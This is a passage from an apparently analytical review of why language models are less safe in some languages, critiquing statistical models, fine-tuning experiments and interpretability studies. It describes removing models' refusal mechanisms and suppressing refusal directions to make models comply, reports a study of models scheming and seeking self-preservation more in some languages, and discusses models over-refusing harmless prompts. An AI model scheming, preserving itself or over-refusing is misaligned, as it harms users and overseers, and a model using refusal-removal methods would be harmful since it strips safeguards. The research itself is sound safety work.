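Since τ picks out prompts that behave oddly in one language, it should detect translation errors well. Zhang and colleagues compared it with four automatic measures of translation quality and with native speakers' ratings in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The automatic measures had a correlation of about −0.10 with τ, so by these measures translation quality explains about 1% of the variation in τ. The native speakers' ratings were almost uncorrelated with τ.

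A weak correlation does not rule out a few very large errors. The native speakers rated 40 of 945 translations as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, although Deng and colleagues had used native translators. Severe mistranslations accounted for six of the 50 most extreme values of τ in these languages, compared with about two expected by chance. In Bengali, a question about selling drugs to children became one about selling them medicine, and a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it up.

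The softened wording of the hot-wiring prompt in Bengali made the language look less safe, contrary to what one might expect, with only 43% of responses counted as safe. Perhaps the wording did not trigger refusals, while the judge still identified the question as being about a car and its alarm.

That one prompt has a large effect on the results for types of harm, so the evidence that models struggle with theft in particular is weaker than it looks. The prompt produced 7 of the 15 largest values of τ, each in a different language, and theft came out as the category with the largest language-specific problems. Among the 100 largest values, those for theft average 4.0. Without the seven, they average about 2.1, which is among the lowest of the 17 categories. Native speakers checked the prompt in only some of these languages, so nobody knows how many of the seven values are due to translation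 errors.

Longer token sequences don't explain τ either, since its correlation with how many more tokens a prompt needs than its English version was 0.01. This only concerns differences between prompts. If poor tokenization makes a whole language harder, the effect is included in γ or δ.

### Whether prompts measure the same thing in every language

In the equation, a prompt's difficulty can change between languages, but its discrimination is the same in all of them. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested how well this assumption holds for capability. They gave about 100 open models of under 20 billion parameters school mathematics problems in 11 languages and a general-knowledge test in 7. They then estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination separately in each language.

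Kendall's *W* measures how closely the question rankings agree across languages, and is 1 if the order is the same in every language. For difficulty, *W* was 0.53 in mathematics and between 0.42 and 0.64 in the six subject areas of the knowledge test. For discrimination, it was 0.19 in mathematics and between 0.13 and 0.32 in the knowledge test. Unrelated rankings would average about 0.09 with 11 languages and 0.14 with 7, so in some subjects the discrimination rankings agreed little better than chance.

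If the same is true of harmful prompts, the shared α will distort δ. Suppose every prompt discriminates half as well in Swahili as in English. On a prompt with a β of zero, a model with a θ of 2 would have log-odds of 2 in English and 1 in Swahili. A model with a θ of −1 would have log-odds of −1 and −0.5. If the fit applies the English discrimination to both languages, the safer model would need a δ of −1 and the less safe one a δ of +0.5. The first would appear less safe in Swahili than in English and the second safer, although both had only become less consistent.

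This resembles the results of Zhang and colleagues, who found negative values of δ for GPT and Claude and positive values for Grok. They also found that responses in low-resource languages were less consistent across repeated attempts. Lower consistency pulls each prompt's unsafe-response rate towards 50%, so it can't explain why Grok's rate falls from 22% in English to 12% in Bengali. The reversal is therefore real, although the sizes of δ may be partly an artefact of lower consistency.

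Dhar and colleagues also found that 48% of the mathematics problems and 32% of the knowledge questions became significantly harder or easier than in English, after allowing for the overall difficulty of the language. In Swahili the figure for knowledge questions was 69%. τ records shifts like these, but under the horseshoe prior they should be rare. The anchor procedure can also fail when about half of the prompts shift and most of them shift in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 59% of the shifts in their data made prompts harder and 41% made them easier. That split would be balanced enough for the procedure to be fairly safe, but the estimate relies on the same anchors.

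The equation also assumes that a single ability, θ, governs how a model handles every prompt. Zhang and colleagues support this with a factor analysis, which estimates how few underlying traits could explain the pattern of responses. The leading trait was 7.4 times as strong as the next on their main set of prompts, but 3.3 times as strong on the second set, only just above their chosen threshold of 3.

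In broader tests, however, models' safety differs along several traits. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One trait accounted for 47% of the variation and fitted poorly, while three accounted for 77%: strictness of refusal, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) found that even within one widely used benchmark, HarmBench, separate abilities for direct requests, requests with a long context and requests for copyrighted text predicted responses better than any single ability did.

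The prompts from Deng and colleagues are mostly short, direct requests, so a single ability is more plausible for them than for HarmBench. It is less clear what that ability represents. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones, with correlations of about 0.7. Zhang and colleagues tested only prompts meant to be harmful, so a positive δ for Grok in Bengali could mean that Grok recognises harm better in Bengali or just that it refuses more of everything in that language.

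A statistical model that omits an ability can also produce false exceptions. Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models that were equally good at refusing overall, and found prompts on which they still differed. Most of those differences disappeared when they compared models that were equally good at refusing the same type of prompt. Some large values of τ could arise in a similar way.

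### Why no term isolates one cause

The terms show where a failure occurs (in a language, in one model's handling of it, or in a single prompt). None of them represents pretraining data, capability or safety-tuning coverage, and a shortage of text can appear in the same places as a shortage of safety data.

| Term | Effect of a shortage of text | Effect of a shortage of safety data |
|---|---|---|
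| γ | Rises if every developer has little text in the language | Rises if every developer did little safety tuning in it |
| δ | Falls for a developer with less text than the others | Falls for a developer that tuned less than the others |
| τ | Rises for prompts with words the models seldom saw | Rises for harms that the safety data left out |

Suppose that all 16 models learned from little Javanese text and that none had any safety tuning in Javanese. If together these make every prompt 0.8 units harder, γ is 0.8, whether the whole effect comes from the lack of text or from the lack of tuning. Every response would have the same probability in both cases. Errors by the judge can also affect γ. In small samples of 30 responses per language, GPT-5.2 agreed with human reviewers almost perfectly in English (a kappa of 0.96) but less well in Bengali (0.73).

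The equation also has no separate term for weak capability. It includes no score on harmless tasks, and θ measures safety in English regardless of what produced it.

The differences between developers are more informative. Swahili text is about equally scarce on the web for everyone, so scarcity alone can't explain why GPT is often least safe in Swahili or Javanese while Grok is least safe in English. Something developers do differently must also affect safety. It could be safety tuning, but they also choose how much of the available text to use and how to filter it. Separating these explanations would require relating δ to the amounts of text and safety data each developer used, which developers rarely publish.

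Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the equation predicts responses that were not used to fit it. Their score is the probability that the equation ranks a random safe response above a random unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5. The score was 0.94 with τ and 0.89 without it when they left out a random fifth of the responses, and 0.875 when they left out a whole language.

The second result is weaker evidence about languages. No one can estimate γ or τ for a language with no responses, and the score was the same with and without τ. The prediction works because a model's safety and a prompt's difficulty tend to be similar across languages. The comparison methods included each model's average rate, which scored 0.70. They did not include each prompt's average across the other languages, which might have scored nearly as well as the full equation.

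### Capability across 63 languages

Some researchers have instead tried to explain differences between languages with measured characteristics. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) did this for capability, using the accuracy of seven open models on 15 benchmarks in up to 63 languages. The benchmarks covered knowledge (called "understanding" in the paper) and reasoning, but not safety.

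Their starting point was a multilevel model:

score = overall average + benchmark effect + language effect + model effect + noise

The statistical model treats each language's effect as a draw from a bell curve and estimates how wide the curve is. Languages typically deviated from the average by 7.8 percentage points in understanding and 8.8 in reasoning.

Uppadhyay and colleagues then added each language's resource class from Joshi and colleagues, its script and family, and its distance from English in grammar, sounds and geography. The typical deviation that remained was 3.5 points in understanding and 2.1 in reasoning. They report the result as a reduction in variance, which is the square of the typical deviation:

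variance explained = 1 − (remaining deviation / original deviation)²

This gives 79% for understanding and 92% for reasoning, with wide 90% ranges of 57% to 93% and 73% to 99%, respectively.

The characteristics explain 79% or 92% of the variance, which does not show that they cause that share of the gap. Even as descriptions, these percentages can mislead, because variance is measured in squared deviations. In understanding, where the characteristics explain 79% of the variance, 45% of the typical deviation remains.

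A more serious problem is that variance measures how much languages differ from one another, not how far they fall behind English. Suppose a developer did safety tuning only in English, and this left the other 62 languages 20 points less safe than English on average. Suppose also that those 62 differ among themselves by a typical 8 points for unrelated reasons. Safety-tuning coverage would then cause the entire average gap to English but explain only about 9% of the variance, because 62 of the 63 languages have the same coverage.

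The characteristics can also predict scores without affecting them. Most languages in the Ge'ez script, such as Amharic and Tigrinya, have little text online, so the script would be correlated with low scores even if it had no effect on the model. By one count in the paper, the languages have about 18 scripts and 19 families. Some of these labels apply to only one or two languages, so the estimated effect of such a label can include anything else peculiar to those languages.

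A later version of the analysis added two properties of each model in each language, the number of tokens per word and the similarity of the model's internal representations to those for English. To measure this similarity, Uppadhyay and colleagues fed each model the same sentences in both languages and compared how its middle layer arranged them. The similarity is high if sentences that lie close together in English have translations that also lie close together. It was the strongest numerical predictor, and an increase of one standard deviation went with scores 6.5 points higher in understanding and 9.4 points higher in reasoning. The paper's discussion lists similarity among the features behind the 79% and 92%, but those figures come from the earlier version of the analysis, which did not include it.

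Adding these properties reduced the apparent effect of resource class from 3.8 points to 2.2 in understanding, and from 5.7 to 3.7 in reasoning. We would expect this if more text improves a model's scores by making it represent a language more as it does English. Similarity to English would then be a mediator, and including it would hide part of the effect of data. It is also almost a measure of capability, since a model that has learned a language well probably represents sentences in that language much like their English translations.

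Uppadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that all of these relationships are correlations, but they are less careful about what remains unexplained. Particular models did about 5 points better or worse in particular languages than the measured factors would predict. They say this is "almost certainly" due to undisclosed choices about pretraining data. That may be right, but the models also differ in their later training, which the analysis didn't measure. Attributing the unexplained part of a safety gap to safety tuning is the same kind of inference.

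### Systematic errors and noise

A model can do worse in a language because it tends towards a different answer there, or because it tends towards the same answer less consistently. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, asked which is more common when models recall facts. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash is asked when the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded. It gives the correct year, 1992, in Hindi but is often wrong in Hebrew. Its Hebrew answers scatter around 1992, whereas they could fall anywhere if it had no access to the fact in that language.

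Repeating a question helps separate noise from systematic error, because averaging the answers removes noise but not systematic error. Piratla and colleagues put two sets of questions to five models, asking each question ten times in each language, and combined the answers. The answers in different languages moved closer together as the number of repetitions grew. They estimate that the differences between languages are noise rather than systematic error for about 90% of the questions in one set and 95% in the other.

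These percentages can overstate how much of the disagreement is noise, because they are the shares of all questions on which the combined answers agreed, including questions that the model answered correctly in both languages from the start. If single answers disagree on 15% of questions and combined answers on 5%, the method would report 95% noise, although noise accounts for only two-thirds of the original disagreements. Piratla and colleagues also limit their conclusion to languages well represented in the training data.

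Refusals could become noisier in the same way. In their account, a noisy language keeps the model's ranking of the options but shrinks the differences between them, which for a choice between refusing and complying means shrinking the log-odds. A model that refuses 99% of the time in English has log-odds of about 4.6. If these halved in Swahili, it would refuse 91% of the time. The unsafe-response rate would rise from 1% to 9% even though refusal was still the more likely response, and a user who kept trying would soon get an answer.

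This kind of gap might be easier to close than one where the model has no tendency to refuse. But it could still come from too little text or too little safety tuning. Piratla and colleagues say the cause of the extra noise is unclear even for facts.

### Scheming and pretraining coverage

Truong, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage*, studied a different safety measure, scheming, which means covertly pursuing one's own aims while appearing to cooperate. They used Petri, a tool in which one language model draws another into a staged situation over several turns and a third grades the second model's behaviour from 1 to 10. They tested Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B in six languages. Its average score across five kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving the user or trying to preserve itself, was 2.1 in both English and Chinese and between 2.6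 and 3.2 in Spanish, Arabic, Portuguese and Vietnamese. The average for these four languages was 34% higher than for English and Chinese.

Much of the difference comes from the self-preservation category, where the model scored 4.4 in Vietnamese but the minimum score of 1.0 in English, Chinese and Arabic. Without that category, the difference falls to 18%.

Truong and colleagues report a two-sided *p*-value of 0.039 from a test that shuffled 30 scores, one for each behaviour in each language, as if they were independent. But coverage varies only by language, and there are only six languages. English and Chinese had the two lowest averages, which is the most extreme result possible. There are 15 ways to choose two languages from six, so this would still happen by chance 6.7% of the time.

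Alibaba doesn't publish how much of the pretraining text is in each language, so Truong and colleagues inferred from reports on related models that English and Chinese dominate, and sorted the languages into two groups on that basis. They also suggest that safety tuning may have concentrated on the same two languages. If so, the two groups differ in safety-tuning coverage as much as in pretraining data, and probably in capability too.

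## Training experiments that vary the text or the safety data

The amounts of pretraining text and safety data rise and fall together across languages, so statistical comparisons can't separate their effects. Experiments can, by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Several teams have changed the safety data, since a small model can learn from a few thousand examples within a day. Hardly anyone has changed the text, which requires repeating at least part of pretraining.

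### At what stage the gap appears

*The Language Barrier*, by Lingfeng Shen and colleagues, was the first detailed attempt to locate the cause. The team compared three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, released in 2023: the model before any tuning, a version they tuned on human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, and Meta's official chat version. They translated the preference data by machine so that every language had the same number of examples. The high-resource languages were English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, and the low-resource ones were Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu.

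GPT-4 sorted the responses into harmful, harmless (the model refused) and irrelevant. The table gives harmful responses as a share of the relevant ones.

| Version of Llama 2 | High-resource | Low-resource | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before tuning | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 |
| After supervised tuning on translations | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 |
| After further reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 |
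| Meta's official chat model | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 |

The reductions the paper reports for the high-resource group are 3 points larger than these levels imply, apparently because they were calculated from the low-resource group's starting rate.

The gap was small after pretraining and widened during tuning, even with equal numbers of examples. Shen and colleagues still attribute it to pretraining, which they think included too little Hausa or Igbo text for the model to learn much from safety examples in those languages. A cause in pretraining can stay hidden until tuning, as in the earlier hypothetical model, where safety tuning barely helped a language with little text.

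Their reward model's accuracy fits this explanation. Given a better and a worse answer, the model picked the better one 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones. The second figure is no better than chance, so the model could not provide a useful training signal about safety in a language such as Hausa. Tuning on one language at a time gave a similar result, since examples in a low-resource language helped neither group of languages.

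But equal numbers of examples don't guarantee equal training. A single translation program produced all the non-English data, and it presumably translates into French better than into Kamba. If the Kamba translations lost the difference between good and bad answers, the reward model would have failed in Kamba even with plenty of Kamba text in pretraining.

Shen and colleagues tested their explanation by tuning ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on multilingual text, on the same translated examples. The harmful rate was 55.0% in high-resource languages and 68.2% in low-resource ones. Both rates are 2.4 points lower than Llama 2's, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. They take this as support because the model with more text gave fewer harmful answers. But if scarce text were the reason for the gap, adding text should have narrowed it. The test is weak either way, since they don't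 report how much text ALMA had gained in the five low-resource languages, and it may have been very little.

#### What happens when irrelevant answers count

A bigger problem is that the harmful rate leaves out irrelevant answers, which made up most of Llama 2's responses in low-resource languages. Multiplying the harmful rate by the share of relevant answers gives the rate of unsafe responses across all prompts. The results are approximate because the published figures are averages over five languages.

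| Version of Llama 2 | Relevant answers, high / low | Unsafe-response rate, high / low |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.0% / 24.8% | 26% / 20% |
| Supervised tuning | 37.8% / 28.2% | 22% / 20% |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.8% / 23.6% | 22% / 18% |
| Official chat model | 90.8% / 36.8% | 32% / 21% |

On this measure, every version gave more harmful answers in the high-resource languages. The chat model's 21-point gap becomes a gap of about 11 points in the opposite direction. Meta's tuning made the model much better at following instructions, including harmful ones, in English and similar languages, but the model still could not follow most prompts in Hausa or Kamba.

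Both measures are legitimate, but they support different explanations. Among relevant answers, tuning reduced harm less in low-resource languages, as Shen and colleagues say. Among all prompts, the rate of harmful answers in low-resource languages stayed between 18% and 21% throughout, and a developer who counted only harmful answers would have found no low-resource problem.

The correction doesn't remove every gap. Shen and colleagues also tested GPT-4, which gave relevant answers to 65% to 82% of prompts in each of nine low-resource languages. Its unsafe-response rate works out to about 22% in those languages and under 1% in high-resource ones. So the reversal is limited to models with poor comprehension, and evidence from Llama 2 may be of little use in explaining the gap in a model with good comprehension.

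### English-only tuning that carried over

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, found that safety tuning in English alone can work well in other languages. They trained six models on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred continuation, here the non-toxic one, more likely relative to the other, without a separate reward model.

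They then gave each model about 1,000 provocative openings in each of 17 languages and had it continue each one 25 times. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic.

| Model | Before | After English-only tuning |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
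| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because Li and colleagues adjusted fewer than 2% of their parameters to save computation.

In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the least pretraining text of the 17. Li and colleagues could largely predict the size of the reduction from the model's accuracy on bilingual sentence retrieval, which had a correlation of 0.73 with the percentage fall in toxicity. This test checks whether the English sentence whose internal representation is closest to that of, say, a Korean sentence is its translation.

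That suggests more text in a language could make the model safer in it by bringing the language's representations closer to the English ones, so that English safety tuning carries over better. But the languages with the highest accuracy were Germanic and Romance ones such as Dutch and Spanish, which share an alphabet and much vocabulary with English. With so few languages, we can't tell from the correlation how much is due to the amount of text and how much to similarity to English.

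Differences in the languages tested probably explain most of the apparent conflict between these results and those of Shen and colleagues. Li and colleagues tested no low-resource languages because their toxicity classifier doesn't support them. Shen and colleagues also found that tuning in one high-resource language helped others, so the two studies agree where their languages overlap.

The outcomes differ too. A model can avoid a toxic continuation just by making certain words less likely, even if it produces nonsense, whereas refusing a request requires it to recognise what the user wants. Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier findings that refusals carry over poorly between languages.

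Differences between the base models explain less, because both teams used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. That model was trained mostly on English, whereas mGPT, BLOOM and Aya-23 are multilingual by design, yet its toxicity still fell by more than half across the 17 languages.

### Changing which languages the safety data covers

Tuning one model several times with safety data in different languages tests coverage more directly. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) did this for 12 European languages in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They started from versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusal mechanism other developers had removed, which made the models about equally unsafe in every group of languages. They then trained the models with DPO on harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and tested them on 1,400 new prompts per language.

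Their low-resource group was Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which all have far more text online than Hausa or Kamba. The table gives the unsafe-response rate for high-resource languages first, then for low-resource ones.

| Safety data | Examples | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, refusals removed | 0 | 59.8% / 59.0% | 67.2% / 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% / 3.3% | 1.2% / 9.1% |
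| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% / 3.9% | 0.6% / 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% / 2.9% | 1.2% / 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1% / 6.0% | 0.2% / 0.8% |
| Meta's official version | Unknown | 2.0% / 18.5% | 1.6% / 4.4% |

Tuning on English examples alone removed most of the harmful answers in every language. In the larger model, it left a gap of 8 points, which tuning on data in all 12 languages nearly closed. This fits the paper's conclusion that English-only tuning isn't enough.

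The smaller model is an exception. In the low-resource languages, it gave harmful answers to 3.3% of prompts after English-only tuning and 6.0% after tuning in all 12 languages, although the paper's text describes the balanced data as best for both models. This may be because the smaller model often stopped replying in the user's language after English-only tuning. The share of replies in the right language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English counts as safe, even though it is less useful to someone who wrote in Slovak.

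The balanced set also had 12 times as many examples as the English one, so some of the larger model's improvement could come from the additional examples rather than the additional languages.

Krasnodębska and colleagues avoided this problem in a second set of runs by tuning the smaller model on one language at a time. Unsafe-response rates in the other 11 languages averaged 2.7% after tuning on English data and 22.0% after tuning on Latvian data. Latvian data lowered the rate in Latvian from 54% to 8.1%, but English data lowered it further, to 6.2%. In 7 of the 11 non-English languages, English safety data worked better than data in the language itself. Safety data seems to be less effective when it is in a language the model is less capable in.

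The official version of the smaller model had a gap of 16.5 points between the two groups. After its refusal mechanism was removed and it was tuned again in English only, the gap was 1.5 points. The pretraining text was the same in both cases, so scarce text alone can't have made the larger gap unavoidable. However, the experiment probably makes the retrained model look better than it is, for two reasons. The test prompts came from the same generator as its training prompts, while Meta's version had not been trained on that generator's output. Removing the refusal mechanism may also have left intact much of what the model had learned about recognising harm, so the few thousand new examples could have merely restored a skill it had already learned.

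The team also did not test how often the models refused harmless prompts that look dangerous. Scores on general-knowledge questions barely fell, but models seldom refuse multiple-choice questions about history or biology, so those scores are a poor measure of unnecessary refusals.

### The same examples with different training methods

The result depends on the training method even when the languages and the number of examples are fixed. In *MPO*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) translated 100 English preference pairs into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili, for a total of 700 pairs including the English ones. They used the same 700 pairs to compare their method with nine others.

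Their method relies on a quantity called the reward gap, which they calculate for a prompt with one safe and one unsafe answer:

reward gap = (log-probability of safe answer / its length) − (log-probability of unsafe answer / its length)

For Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English, 0.60 in Arabic and 0.05 in Swahili. A gap of 1.58 means the model gave an average token of the safe answer almost five times the probability of an average token of the unsafe answer. In Swahili the two were nearly equally probable.

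DPO trains directly on the translated pairs, including their errors. Multilingual reward gap optimization (MPO) instead trains the model to bring the reward gap for a Swahili prompt closer to the gap for the English original. A penalty keeps the model's internal representations of English prompts close to what they were before training. The table shows the unsafe-response rates Zhao and colleagues reported on the 315 prompts from Deng and colleagues' study.

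| Language | Before | After DPO | After MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6% | 6.3% | 2.2% |
| Arabic | 16.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Korean | 52.4% | 15.9% | 4.8% |
| Bengali | 49.5% | 22.9% | 12.4% |
| Swahili | 37.8% | 37.1% | 10.8% |

DPO improved English but made almost no difference in Swahili, so the gap between them widened from 23 to 31 points. MPO did much better with the same examples and no extra text. A researcher who had tried only DPO might have concluded, like Shen and colleagues, that the model knew too little Swahili to learn from safety data.

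This result depended on using the English reward gap as the target. Using the Bengali gap instead raised the average rate across languages from 32% to 58%. Adding data helped less than using a better method. Increasing the data from 100 to 400 examples per language brought diminishing returns for every method, and some of the older methods got worse.

#### A retest with a different judge

A later test casts doubt on how much safer MPO made the model. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) ran the public MPO version of Llama 3.1 on the same prompts with a different judge. In Bengali, Swahili and Javanese together, the official Llama gave harmful answers to 4.3% of prompts and the MPO version to 5.1%. With 945 prompts, that difference is well within sampling error.

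The two teams seem to have counted different things. Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as failed only if the model gave a meaningful refusal, so an irrelevant answer in Swahili could count as a successful attack. Neuwinger and colleagues counted only harmful compliance. MPO may therefore have turned confused answers into clear refusals without greatly reducing the number of harmful answers. That would still be useful, but it wouldn't show that 100 examples can close a gap in harmful answers.

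The second judge can also be wrong. When Neuwinger and colleagues compared it with two other models on harmful prompts in low-resource languages, agreement was low, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.42.

### Languages left out of the safety data

Neuwinger and colleagues also ran the largest of these experiments, with safety data in 44 languages. Language models often refuse to translate harmful prompts, so the team first replaced the dangerous words with labelled blanks, such as one for an illegal substance. A model translated the remaining text and then filled the blanks in the target language. The team also made harmless versions of the prompts by filling the same blanks with innocent words, and used these to teach the models not to refuse everything.

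They trained several models on this data, first with supervised tuning and then with DPO, and tested them on 200 harmful requests translated into 59 languages. The safety data did not include 16 of those languages.

| Model | 43 covered languages, before → after | 16 uncovered languages, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
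| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

Languages with no safety data ended up within about a percentage point of the rest. If this holds generally, a developer needs safety examples in enough languages, but not in every one. Many of the uncovered languages have close relatives in the training data. Catalan resembles Spanish, for example, and Bosnian is very similar to Croatian and Serbian. But Basque has no known relatives, and its rate in Llama still fell from 29.2% to 1.5%.

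In Hausa, tuning lowered Apertus's rate of harmful answers only from 11.1% to 6.9%, a much smaller improvement than in most languages. Hausa was low-resource and the safety data didn't cover it, so it's impossible to tell from this one result which factor mattered. The safety data did cover Amharic, where the rate fell from 31.8% to 1.3% in Apertus but rose from 5.8% to 23.1% in Olmo. Perhaps Olmo understood too little Amharic before tuning to produce many harmful answers, and the tuning taught it enough to do so. This is a guess, because Neuwinger and colleagues didn't measure comprehension.

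Comparing models gives some idea of how pretraining changes the effect of the same safety data, though the two models here also differ in many other ways. Apertus is a Swiss model built to be multilingual, while Olmo is mainly English. Outside English, Apertus refused 10.3% of the harmless twins before the tuning and 6.3% after it. Olmo's rate rose from 2.7% to 19.8%, although its rate in English stayed at about 10%. In other languages, then, Olmo became safer partly by refusing harmless requests, as one would expect of a model that has trouble telling them from harmful ones. The figures overstate the problem a little, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

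The tuning also lowered Llama's score in school mathematics from 84.0% to 68.5%, so it reduced capability as well as adding safety data. The measured gap between languages again depends on the judge. For the official Apertus, harmful answers were 4.1 points more common in translation than in English according to the main judge, but 1.6 points less common according to another. All three judges' ratings showed that the tuning reduced harmful answers, so that result is more secure than the size or direction of the gap.

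#### Plenty of text but no safety data

Chinese in Alibaba's Qwen models is the opposite case, a language with plenty of pretraining text. Yoon and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3 8B from the base model, both on 60,000 general instructions split evenly across six languages. They added 20,000 English safety examples to one version's training data and 20,000 harmless instructions to the other's, so any difference between the two versions must come from this added data.

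The experiment measured helpfulness rather than harm. A judge compared the two versions' answers to harmless prompts that look dangerous, and the team recorded how often it preferred the version without safety data. A high figure means that safety tuning made the answers less helpful. The figure was 57.9% in English and between 39.5% and 43.8% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. The models' Korean was too garbled to score. The safety data was in English, and little of its effect in English carried over to the other languages scored, even Chinese (41.5%), which has abundant text.

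Yoon and colleagues estimated the same loss of helpfulness in Alibaba's released Qwen3 32B by removing its refusal mechanism. Chinese (55.6%) was close to English (57.4%), while Thai was lower (45.0%). They suggest that Alibaba did much of its safety tuning in Chinese. If so, the languages covered by safety tuning explain why Chinese resembles English in this model but Thai in the other, since both models were trained on plenty of Chinese text. However, the comparison involves models of different sizes and two ways of measuring the loss, and a loss of helpfulness is only an indirect sign of protection against harmful requests.

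### The missing experiment

All these studies change the safety data, or compare models that differ in many ways. A full experiment would change both the text and the safety data for one language and leave everything else alone. For Swahili, the results of Neuwinger and colleagues come close to filling half of the table:

| Llama 3.1 8B in Swahili | Official tuning | With added multilingual safety data |
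|---|---|---|
| Existing amount of Swahili text | 16.8% unsafe | 2.6% unsafe |
| Much more Swahili text | Not tested | Not tested |

Even the top row doesn't isolate the effect of Swahili safety data, because Meta may have included some Swahili in its own safety tuning and the added data covered 43 other languages. The bottom row is empty for every low-resource language in these studies. The ALMA experiment comes closest to filling it, but it tested the extra text only together with translated safety data, and the paper doesn't report how much of that text was in the languages concerned. Without the bottom row, nobody can tell how much of the gap more text would close, or whether text and safety data work better together than separately.

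To isolate the effect of pretraining text, an experiment would have to add the text before safety tuning, because adding it to a finished model can also weaken the model's refusals. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 1B answered harmful requests much more often after fine-tuning on harmless data in every language tested except Irish. Compliance with adversarial prompts often doubled.

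Controlled pretraining experiments on safety are possible. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compares models first trained on safety data at different points in pretraining, and finds that introducing this data at the start or a fifth of the way through generally works best. The experiment did not vary the amount of text in each language.

There may not be enough additional Swahili text to run the experiment at full scale. It would be easier to remove text from a language that has plenty. A developer could pretrain two small models that differ only in the amount of French text in their pretraining data, then tune each with and without French safety examples. This would give all four combinations in a single language, so differences in script, culture or translation quality would not confuse the comparison. The tests would have to count irrelevant answers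 and refusals of harmless prompts as well as harmful answers.

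## What happens inside the model when it fails to refuse

Researchers can look for the cause of a safety gap inside a trained model, as well as by changing how a model is trained. When a model answers a harmful request in Hausa, they can't tell from the answer alone whether it failed to register the harm or registered it and answered anyway. If it failed to register the harm, the likely causes are scarce Hausa text and weak capability in the language. If it registered the harm but still answered, the more likely cause is safety tuning that taught it to refuse in English without connecting refusal to harm expressed in Hausa.

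### Hidden states and refusal directions

A language model processes a prompt in a series of steps called layers, of which Llama 3.1 8B has 32. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, which is a list of several thousand numbers. People can rarely interpret the individual numbers, but prompts with something in common tend to have similar hidden states.

Researchers can measure how a model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. They average the hidden states for many harmful prompts, do the same for many harmless ones, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a direction from the harmless prompts to the harmful ones, and each new prompt gets a score for how far along that direction it lies. For example, suppose each hidden state had two numbers instead of thousands, and the harmful prompts averaged (8, 3) and the harmless ones (2, 3). The averages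 differ only in the first number, so a prompt at (7, 5) would score 7 and one at (3, 1) would score 3.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that, in English, a direction in a model's activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts also controls whether the model refuses. When the researchers suppressed this direction, models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Strengthening it made models refuse harmless requests, such as one for three health benefits of yoga. Researchers therefore call it the refusal direction.

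### A direction that many languages share

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) tests whether the English refusal direction also works in other languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues used Google Translate to translate harmful and harmless prompts into 13 other languages and tested models from the Yi, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. A classifier sorted the responses into refusals and compliance. The table gives the compliance rate on 572 harmful prompts before any intervention, for three models and five of the 14 languages.

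| Model | English | German | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 10.0% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 21.0% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 4.5% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

Suppressing the English direction greatly increased compliance in the other languages too. Directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, raising compliance to nearly 90% or higher in nearly every language. Strengthening a direction reduced compliance to about zero in most languages. The models therefore seem to refuse by much the same mechanism in every language where they refuse reliably. The exception was Yoruba, where strengthening the English direction in Gemma lowered compliance only from 58% to 28%.

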